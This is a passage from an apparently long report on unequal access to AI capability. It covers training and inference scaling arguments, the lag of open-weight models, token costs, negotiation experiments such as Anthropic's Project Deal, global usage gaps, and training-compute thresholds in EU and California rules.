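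The argument also rests on how well models predict a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether it applies to models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, as the leading models now do. A small difference in prediction error can hide a large difference in ability. For example, arithmetic makes up very little of ordinary text, so a model that can't add predicts that text almost as well as one that can.

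### Capped and uncapped measures

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues found that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*). They prove that the gap eventually vanishes on any measure with an upper limit. Both models keep approaching that limit, so the gap between them can't be larger than the weaker model's distance from it.

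Suppose two developers start with equal budgets. One keeps its budget fixed, and the other multiplies its budget by 3.6 every year. After five years, the second uses 3.6⁵, or about 605, times as much compute as the first, a difference of 2.8 orders of magnitude. Both also get a 3.9-fold gain each year from better chips and methods.

Their models can be scored in two ways. The first is a test capped at 100%, on which both start at 10% and every tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a right answer. This produces the S-shaped curve that test scores usually follow. The second measure has no cap and rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute.

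| Years | Compute ratio | Fixed budget, capped test | Growing budget, capped test | Gap on capped test | Gap on uncapped measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 18% | 28% | 11 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 47 | 44% | 83% | 39 points | 17 points |
| 5 | 605 | 74% | 98% | 24 points | 28 points |
| 10 | 366,000 | 98.7% | 99.997% | 1.3 points | 56 points |

The numbers for the test are invented, but both kinds of measure are in use. Most benchmarks have a top score of 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has no top score. Epoch AI found that the leading models had gained 14 points a year on the index since reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

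Even on the capped test, the two models are far apart if we count wrong answers. In the tenth year, the fixed-budget model gets one question in 76 wrong, and the other model gets one in 34,000 wrong. On a job that needs 100 right answers in a row, the fixed-budget model would succeed 27% of the time and the other 99.7%. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so this kind of reliability continues to require a lot of compute.

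The gap can also vanish on a measure with no cap, if the measure grows slowly enough. For the gap to vanish, an uncapped measure that grows smoothly must grow more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithm of a number roughly counts its digits. In the example, C gains digits about 1.9 times as fast under the growing budget as under the fixed one, so in the long run it has about 1.9 times as many. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so the gap on a measure that grows like log log C settles at a fixed size.

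That is a very demanding condition. When C goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰, log C doubles from 20 to 40, but log log C rises only from 1.3 to 1.6. A measure that gains a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in compute grows far faster than log log C, so the gap on that measure keeps widening.

### Two software engineers

Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually serve this engineer about as well as an expensive one. The other engineer wants to hand over the longest task the agent can do at a tolerable error rate. Tasks can always get longer, so this engineer keeps benefiting from a stronger model.

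Their projection applies this to METR's time horizons. It assumes that both models start level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and that the fixed-budget model advances along METR's trend at 55% of the frontier's speed. At the start of 2027, the frontier model would complete 67% of four-hour tasks and the fixed-budget model 26%. Ten years later, both would complete at least 99%, so the engineer who checks every few hours would hardly notice a difference.

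The 50% time horizon is the useful figure for the engineer who wants longer tasks. In 2027 it would be about 9 hours for the frontier model and a little over 1 hour for the other model. In 2037 it would be 1.3 million hours, or about 650 working years, for the frontier model and 20 working weeks for the other.

Fogelson and colleagues call these estimates stylised, and the trend behind them has already proved too slow. It gives about three hours for the best model of February 2026, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month.

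People in direct competition may care only about who is ahead. Any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a player who wants to beat human opponents needs no more compute. But in a match between two chess programs, the stronger one still wins more often. For the same reason, Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to keep an advantage in fields like trading and litigation.

The question of why a battery fades, from the start of this report, is closer to beating a human at chess. It has a correct answer, and once a cheap model can reliably find it, a better model adds little. But a company racing to patent a better battery has to beat whatever models its competitors are using that year.

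### Extending the argument to inference compute

The argument so far concerns training. Most people never train a model, so what they can run matters more to them.

Gundlach and colleagues model a user who pays a fixed price per token. They assume that the price of a given ability falls ninefold a year, the slowest rate in the estimates they draw on, so each year the user can run a model effectively nine times larger. A model nine times larger normally takes about 81 times the compute to train. When they also account for better training methods, the model this user can afford improves as if its training compute grew about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the frontier. At these rates, a millionfold gap in training compute would close in about five years, and the user could then afford the frontier model.

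Expecting falling prices to close the gap seems too optimistic, because it assumes that the developer will sell its best model and that an answer always takes the same number of tokens. A reasoning model may generate 50,000 tokens where an older model generated 400, which would cancel more than two years of prices falling ninefold a year.

Fogelson and colleagues instead compare two users whose token budgets grow at different rates. When a system makes repeated attempts and something can check the answers, the share of problems it solves often follows

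log(share solved) = a × k^b,

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative constants. With a = −3 and b = −0.5, for example, one attempt solves 5% of the problems, 100 solve 74%, 10,000 solve 97% and a million solve 99.7%. A company that can always afford 100 times as many attempts as a subscriber leads by 69 points while the subscriber can afford one attempt. Its lead falls to 23 points when the subscriber can afford 100, and to 3 when the subscriber can afford 10,000. Cheaper tokens can therefore narrow the gap on a fixed set of problems even if the ratio between the budgets never changes.

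The evidence on task length is mixed. Fogelson and colleagues report sharply diminishing returns to inference compute on METR's time horizon, which would limit what a rich user can gain. But in AISI's cyber tests, using 20 times as many tokens lengthened the time horizon about sevenfold. If that pattern continued, a user with 100 times another user's tokens could always complete tasks about 20 times as long, and the difference in hours would grow as both budgets grew.

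A rich user can also run more tasks without spending more on each. Fogelson and colleagues leave the economic value of this to future work. It could matter more than a rich user's other advantages, because a company with a thousand useful jobs for an agent gains from each one it can afford to run.

### How far open-weight models trail

Because anyone can download open-weight models, researchers often use them to measure how quickly abilities spread. They take an open model's score and count the days since a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

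The lag varies by domain. The table also uses tests by AISI and CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and figures from Epoch AI and Mozilla.

| What the test measures | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Artificial Analysis data) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability (CAISI) | June 2026 | 6 months |
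| Length of software tasks (Mozilla, from METR data) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |

CAISI and AISI both tested GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June 2026. CAISI found its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Both found it close to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cyber tasks. But on AISI's long simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. GLM-5.2 was thus four months behind on short tasks and seven on long ones, which fits the idea that the gap closes more slowly where tasks can keep getting longer.

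AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, then found a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap widened again. The visual result comes from a test on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

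A lag in months is also a rough measure. Epoch AI equates its four-month lag with 8 points on its index, but at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The two averages needn't agree, because new models arrive in jumps, but a one-month difference between two estimates probably means little.

These comparisons also use only models that the public can buy. If OpenAI's internal lead of at least 33 days over its customers is typical, someone using Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December was at least four months behind the developers' own staff.

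### Whether the lag is shrinking

The gap shows no clear trend. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in 2026. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that open models' lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin, who founded an AI company, didn't take the result seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. When Raschka published on 3 December, the lag was 93 days.

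Mozilla's reported growth rates warrant similar caution. The length of tasks they can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models can now handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but few other measures suggest that open models will catch up.

A steady lag is a surprisingly good result for open-weight developers, and the meek-models argument doesn't explain it. By that argument's numbers, a developer with a fixed budget advances only about half as far each year as the frontier does. It would fall nearly six months further behind every year, even as the gap closed on tests with a maximum score. Open-weight developers have kept the lag steady by also raising their spending and by learning from the leaders.

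In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers how developers with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. Copying a published idea helps, but a developer that copies it at once still needs perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leaders can copy ideas too. Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, probably helps more. Epoch AI doubts that these methods together can make up for a tenfold difference.

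Distillation also works less well for the small models that people can run at home. DeepSeek trained other models on the outputs of R1. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 80%, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

The lag could easily grow. Leicht expects developers to restrict access to their models' outputs, because they can't recover their research costs if someone copies each model within six months. Epoch AI points to American data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, and to export controls that limit the chips Chinese developers can buy. Developers can also use internal models to speed up their research. Some companies that release open weights today may stop, and Meta and Alibaba have each considered doing so.

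The same lag can matter more or less to users at different times. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. Open models became useful for this work without getting much closer to the frontier. Mozilla likewise reports that both open and closed models can do tasks of under eight hours.

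### Falling prices for a given ability

For someone with a fixed budget, price can matter more than the release date. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined over 5,000 open language models and found that the size needed to reach a given average score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Smaller models need less memory and less computing per token. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models released no more than a year earlier.

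Closed models have become cheaper too. Puri notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in early 2023, and about a fifteenth of that for GPT-4.1, which performs similarly on many benchmarks. GPT-4.1 came out two years after GPT-4, so the price fell about fourfold a year, less than half the rate that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

Benchmarks may exaggerate these gains. Puri warns that developers may have tuned small models to the tests, and Epoch AI says that small distilled models often do worse on tasks that require remembering many facts. A user who replaces last year's large model with this year's small one may get worse answers about an obscure battery chemistry, even if both models have the same benchmark score.

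Gundlach and colleagues compared models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, and found that their scores on one knowledge test had become much closer by 2025. But scores on the test can't exceed 100%, so the gap was bound to close eventually. When they compared models by size instead, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, though they considered the data inconclusive.

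### The cost of the newest models

Leicht objects that these savings apply to old abilities. Better efficiency may make a model as good as Claude Mythos cheap next year, but it won't make Mythos's successor cheaper than Mythos. Someone who needs the best model because a competitor or attacker has it gains little when last year's model gets cheap. Leicht adds that frontier capabilities have been getting more expensive for years.

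That claim is too strong if price is measured per token. Output from Mythos Preview cost about as much as GPT-4's had three years earlier. Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched soon after Leicht's essay appeared, cost less than half as much. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is also cheaper than GPT-6 Astra.

Leicht's claim holds up better for the cost of a task, because the number of tokens worth buying has grown much faster than the price of a token has fallen. A 1,000-token answer from GPT-4 cost 12 cents in 2023, and there was little point in spending a hundred dollars on one question. Current models keep improving on some tasks as they use more tokens, up to 100 million, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes proof.

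Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, even though the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Leicht expects companies and countries to compete for the limited supply.

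### Who pays to run an open-weight model

Ord pointed out that the free download of an open-weight model is worth less when the user has to pay for a lot of inference compute. This makes open-weight models less promising for poorer users, for whom they would otherwise seem to be the best hope.

By Ord's rule of thumb, using ten times more inference compute improves a model's ability about as much as using five times more training compute. A developer could therefore get about the same ability by training a model with 25 times the compute or by having the original model use 100 times as much on each answer. Suppose an answer from the original model costs a tenth of a cent. The model with more training would probably be about five times larger and cost half a cent per answer, while the original model with longer reasoning would cost ten cents. A student who asks 1,000 questions a month would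 pay $5 to use the larger model and $100 to use the original with longer reasoning, even though both are free to download and about equally good.

The student can use open models without owning the hardware, because hosting companies run them and charge by the token. Competition between hosts keeps prices down, and Ord suggests that a shift towards inference compute might leave more room for small companies, since less of the total cost comes before the first sale. But AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with GLM-5.2 would cost $46, which many of the people who now use ChatGPT for free can't afford.

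## Who gains and who loses from unequal capability

A student who can't afford a $46 run on an open-weight model may not need one. Whether it matters that others can afford one depends partly on what they use it for.

Ord cites Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as everyone else and that "no amount of money can get you a better coke". Ord thinks the same was true of AI assistance until extra inference compute began to improve answers. That compute costs money each time it is used, so people with more money can buy better answers.

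### What Ord's argument assumes

AI assistance was never as widely available as Coca-Cola. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basic electricity, connectivity or computing needed to use AI. Price also excludes people. At the US price, ChatGPT Plus costs $240 a year, which is 1.2% of GDP per head in a country where GDP per head is $20,000 and 12% where it is $2,000. The equality Ord describes held among people who were already fairly well off by world standards.

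Extra compute improves answers to some questions. In AISI's tests, it raised scores on very hard academic questions by about 12 points but did almost nothing for medical conversations. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that the hidden reasoning models do before answering accounted for 94.7% of the cost of the generated text in the median run. Raising the effort setting increased that share but often improved accuracy only slightly. A customer who always picks the highest setting may be paying mostly for reasoning that doesn't change the answer.

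Subscriptions also weaken the link between money and compute. A fully used $20 plan can cover work that would cost hundreds of dollars at per-token prices, and paying $500 instead of $100 buys more usage and speed but not a better model. Ord's argument applies best to organisations that pay per token, because they can keep adding compute to a single problem for as long as it helps.

Few individuals pay for AI services, and most who do have inexpensive plans. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found from the card transactions of 174 million US consumers that about 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Younger and higher-income people were the most likely to pay, but nearly all subscribers had plans costing $30 a month or less.

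Many people may get better access through their jobs. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 373 Americans who had used AI for work, a third used a service from their employer, 11% used both an employer's service and their own, and half used a personal subscription or no subscription. Two people with the same salary can therefore have very different tools if only one of them works for a company that buys tokens.

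### Rival and non-rival uses

If one statistics student has a better AI tutor than another, the other student learns no less because of it. The same is true of two patients who ask what their test results mean. These uses are non-rival, meaning one person's better answer takes nothing from anyone else. Someone with a weaker model might reasonably want a stronger one, but has no reason to want others to lose theirs.

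In a rival use, one side's gain is at least partly the other's loss. If a buyer's agent gets $500 off the price of a car, the seller receives $500 less. A fund that understands a company's accounts before other investors do can buy shares from people who would have asked for more. These outcomes depend on how good a user's model is compared with the other side's, so a user can get worse results even if their own model is as good as before.

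Many activities have both rival and non-rival parts. Learning chemistry is non-rival until the students compete for ten university places. Medical advice is non-rival, but using an agent to get the last appointment with a specialist is rival. Sharp and colleagues raise the possibility that affluent people will use premium agents to get better results from healthcare and legal systems. In mathematics, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations meant other mathematicians could no longer publish first, but all of them can now use the theorem.

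In litigation, one side's advantage is largely the other's disadvantage, and the sides were often very unequal before AI. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, notes that landlords hire attorneys for eviction cases while tenants usually don't, and that having a lawyer lowers an immigrant's chance of removal from the United States by 35 percentage points. Frazier expects unequal AI to widen these gaps, and links to a Reuters report that the law firm Kirkland plans to spend $500 million on its own AI platform.

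That is possible, but a tenant who has no help might gain more from a free chatbot than the landlord's attorney gains from an expensive one, because the attorney already knows which deadlines matter and which defences work. Frazier's figures show how much a lawyer's help is worth, but not how AI changes either side's chances.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

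Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know about the two models, or which market was real, until they had completed a survey. The real one was an all-Opus market. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

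The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
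| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average item cost about $20, so the price effects were 12% to 13%. The difference in the number of deals was larger. People averaged between five and six deals in each market, or 782 in total across the four markets, so two more deals was a big increase. In one case, the same seller offered the same broken bicycle to the same buyer in two markets, and it sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

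Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18 and to other Opus agents at an average of $18.63. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of having a weaker buyer, probably because the two groups of deals involved different items.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The survey showed them their results from all four markets, which is more information than an ordinary customer would have. Perhaps they couldn't tell that they had done worse, or they thought a price $2.50 higher or lower was still fair for an unwanted object.

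Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on whether items sold or on prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. A user with a weak agent probably couldn't have overcome the disadvantage by telling it to bargain harder.

The participants were volunteers from a single company, trading small sums with colleagues, and some had asked their agents to be nice. People might watch the price more closely in a larger purchase, such as a house. Anthropic also notes that the completed deals weren't a random sample, so the price effects may be overstated if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

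The experiment compared two models, not one model at different levels of inference compute, so it is better evidence about the gap between a free user's model and a subscriber's than about the effect of the extra compute in Ord's argument.

### Other tests of unequal agents

An earlier simulation also found that the side with the weaker model got a worse price. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Compared with deals where DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, buyers with a much weaker model paid up to 2.1% more, and sellers with one received 9.5% less on average. The average payment was about $1.4 million because the products included real estate, so a 2.1% increase is almost $30,000.

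The 9.5% figure is a fall in the sellers' revenue, so their profit falls by a larger percentage. If a product costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a price 9.5% lower cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50.

Weak models also made basic buying mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, went over its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. The problem was worst when the user had little to spend.

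Stronger models can also make a deal better for both sides. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew the expected demand. With the same model on both sides, the strongest models achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint gain and the weakest achieved 91.0%. The weakest models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

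The stronger model didn't always get the larger share, though. Between two OpenAI models, the stronger one did better, and swapping their roles moved the split by about 17 percentage points. But Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, was very capable by other measures and still kept only 27% of the gain when selling to other developers' best models. A company could therefore pay for an excellent model that concedes too much when negotiating.

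Liang and Xu also varied the inference compute by running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Higher effort led to faster agreements, but any effect on the split was too small to distinguish from chance. Both sides had the same setting, however, so neither had an advantage.

A small test on tic-tac-toe comes closer to a contest with unequal compute. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), two small OpenAI models played against a perfect opponent. Raising effort from low to high increased the share of optimal moves by about 15 percentage points and used five to seven times as many tokens. But GPT-5 mini played about as well with 763 tokens per move as the smaller GPT-5 nano did with 7,248. Again, using a better model improved play with far fewer tokens than adding compute did.

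The most direct test of Ord's concern in a competitive setting would give both sides the same model but one side a much larger token budget, and none of these experiments did that. There is good evidence that having the weaker model gets people worse prices in a negotiation, but little evidence yet on whether having less compute does.

### Access, use and benefit

People have access to an AI system if they can use it, and they benefit if it improves something for them. Most available figures measure use, which is a poor guide to either access or benefit.

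Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), this share was 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South in the first quarter, and the gap was still widening. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%. The United States came 21st with 31.3%, which lack of access can't explain, because Americans can get almost every model as early as anyone.

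AI use also varies within the United States. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports average use of 32.9% in metropolitan counties and less in rural ones. Surveys can give much higher totals. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found that 50% of Americans had used AI in the past week. Because estimates for one country differ this much, it seems unwise to compare countries using figures from different sources.

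The differences are greater when researchers measure how much people use AI. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a country's use of Claude was closely related to its income. Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, while India used it 0.27 times as much and Nigeria 0.2 times. Singapore's use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times Nigeria's. These figures cover only Claude, and people in some countries may prefer other products.

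Benefit is the hardest to measure. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, used Anthropic's data to estimate how much labour cost AI saves in different occupations. In developing economies, a small group of professionals accounted for almost all of these savings. AI use in a country could therefore rise a good deal without much benefit to its farmers or shop workers.

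In January 2026, Anthropic reported that the education level of people's prompts closely matched that of the answers, and suggested that countries with more educated populations might benefit more, regardless of how much they use AI. The Financial Times ran a headline saying that rich countries' greater use of AI risked deepening inequality. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objects that the report doesn't really support this. The objection seems fair, since a match between prompts and answers doesn't show how anyone's income changed.

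Practice may also matter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* describes a later finding that people got better results the longer they had used Claude. Some of the difference could be because people who got poor results gave up before becoming long-term users. But if practice does help, people who start late will be behind for a while even with the same subscription.

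These figures show that richer countries and better-educated people use AI more and probably benefit more. None of them connects the access tier a person uses with what they gain from it, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from having better models or more compute, and how much from electricity, skills and the kind of work people do.

### Universities and companies

A university can buy the same tokens as a company, but it can't run experiments on the same scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. A university with a cluster of 1,000 H100s would have about 1/1,700 of that computing power.

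*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* relies on earlier studies of this divide rather than measuring it. A 2020 study described a "de-democratisation" of AI research, and a 2024 study found that unequal access to compute threatened academic contributions and independent scrutiny. Companies can help by giving universities cloud credits, but this may draw researchers towards topics that suit the donor's products.

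Researchers compete with companies for discoveries and staff, so some of what companies gain from having more computing power is what researchers lose. But if nobody outside a company has enough computing power to check its claims, everyone who relies on those claims is worse off, including customers on the most expensive plans.

### The case that everyone gains

ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, and most of them presumably don't pay. In OpenAI's own test of its August 2026 models, the free model reduced faulty answers almost as much as the subscriber model, so free users got most of the improvement on that measure.

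The capability gap between free users and subscribers can grow even when both groups gain. Suppose free users can complete 10 useful tasks a week and subscribers 20, and better models raise these numbers to 30 for free users and 80 for subscribers. The gap grows from 10 tasks to 50, but free users can do three times as much. If the tasks subscribers complete don't reduce the benefit free users get from theirs, it would be odd to say that free users have lost.

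Even in a negotiation, a buyer can gain when the seller upgrades to a more capable agent. Suppose two weak agents achieve 91% of the possible joint gain and split it equally, so each side gets 45.5%. If the seller's upgrade raised the total to 98.9%, the buyer would be better off with any share of that total above 46%, and worse off with a smaller one. When price is the only thing to settle, there is no extra gain to share, so the buyer loses whatever the seller gains.

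AI may also help less skilled people most. Sharp and colleagues cite several workplace studies in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff, but they doubt the same will hold for agents that manage whole workflows with little human input. Their doubt is reasonable, because such an agent does the job itself instead of helping a novice do it better.

Competition between developers can also protect consumers. Egan and colleagues expect consumers to keep much of the value that AI services create, unless the quality gap between models grows substantially. They found that people are very sensitive to price and switch services readily, with only 20% to 45% of customers staying with a provider for a year.

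In poorer countries, less powerful AI systems may be the most useful. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that cheap "small AI" can bring scarce expertise to millions of people through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. It says AI is already helping with medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson planning. These uses are mostly non-rival, so a farmer still benefits from a better forecast even if a hedge fund runs a more powerful system. But the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* warns that weak electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions prevent many countries from turning access into productivity.

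Agents could also help people deal with companies that already have power over them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that people with weaker agents will probably lose to people with stronger ones, but argues that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms have over their users. A shopper with a mediocre agent might do worse than a shopper with an excellent one, but still do better than today, when shoppers have no agent to counter a shop's pricing software.

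The optimistic case is strong for learning, health advice and most everyday questions, where people gain from a better model whatever others have. It is weaker where people compete. Wheeler (2026) argues in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone won't close the gap, and this is most plausible in competitive uses. A cheaper model helps a tenant prepare for court, but the landlord can now buy a better one for the same money as before.

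### How inequality may enter politics

The political effects may not depend on how large the capability gap is. Soon after OpenAI introduced its $200 plan, Leicht argued in *The Politics of Inference Scaling* that prices alone would give people the impression of an unfair gap, even if cheap models turned out to be nearly as good. People could easily tell a story about a rich technology elite that keeps the best AI for itself and plans to use it to eliminate ordinary people's jobs.

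Leicht expected the story to come mainly from groups that feared losing work to AI, as dockworkers have feared automation. Leicht also thought that people worried about AI safety would be tempted to adopt it because it could win them allies against the developers, but that this would be a mistake because it would muddle their message, strain their coalition and damage their reputation. The two groups may both dislike OpenAI, but they want opposite things from it, since one wants fewer people to have dangerous abilities and the other wants more people to have the best models.

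Leicht predicted that arguments about AI inequality would come mostly from people who wanted to slow AI down. Such arguments have since appeared, including Wheeler's "token divide" and Frazier's "tokenocracy", both from 2026. But Frazier uses inequality to argue for spreading AI faster, and wants Congress to act so that more people can use AI.

Leicht also expected calls for governments to provide AI themselves, but was sceptical of them because state-led AI development had a poor record. Public computing programmes are one way governments could provide it. Leicht thought governments would also worry more about depending on other countries for AI. A country can't stockpile AI the way it stockpiles oil, because it can't store answers to questions nobody has asked yet, and a downloaded model is of little use without the data centres to run it. Foreign customers who lost access to Fable 5 overnight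 under the US export directive have reason to share that worry.

If Leicht is right that impressions matter most, political anger may not match people's actual losses. A free user may resent a $500 plan that would hardly improve the answers to their questions. People in Project Deal who had weaker agents got worse deals but rated them as fair.

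## What the gap does to safety testing and regulation

Regulators and safety testers can miss a capability gap, because a model that looks harmless in a test may do much more for someone who can pay for more inference compute. This makes it harder to decide which models need scrutiny and to test them properly.

### Training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers can't have every model tested, so they use the number of arithmetic operations that went into training as a rough guide to which models might be dangerous.

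In the EU, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. The current legal text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), sets a threshold ten times higher. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward that threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties under SB 53.

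| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | One test of whether a model is general-purpose at all | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties on safety and transparency | In force |
| President Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ | Reports to the US government | Rescinded |

The first row comes from *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), by Technology's Legal Edge. The last row is historical, as Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

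In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute thresholds as a first filter. A model that exceeds the threshold gets a closer look, which helps determine which safety measures it needs. They also say regulators should update the thresholds and use other measures alongside them.

A compute threshold can cover too many models or too few. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that the threshold might soon pick out the wrong models, in a statement reproduced in EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*. Inference compute creates the opposite risk, that a dangerous model stays below the threshold.

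### The exchange rate between training and inference

Ord proposed a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

Pre-training is the initial phase of training. The 0.7 is near the middle of Ord's range of 0.5 to 1.

Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's. A user then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, or four orders of magnitude more. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. That is well above both thresholds. At a rate of 0.5, it would still perform like one trained with 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold.

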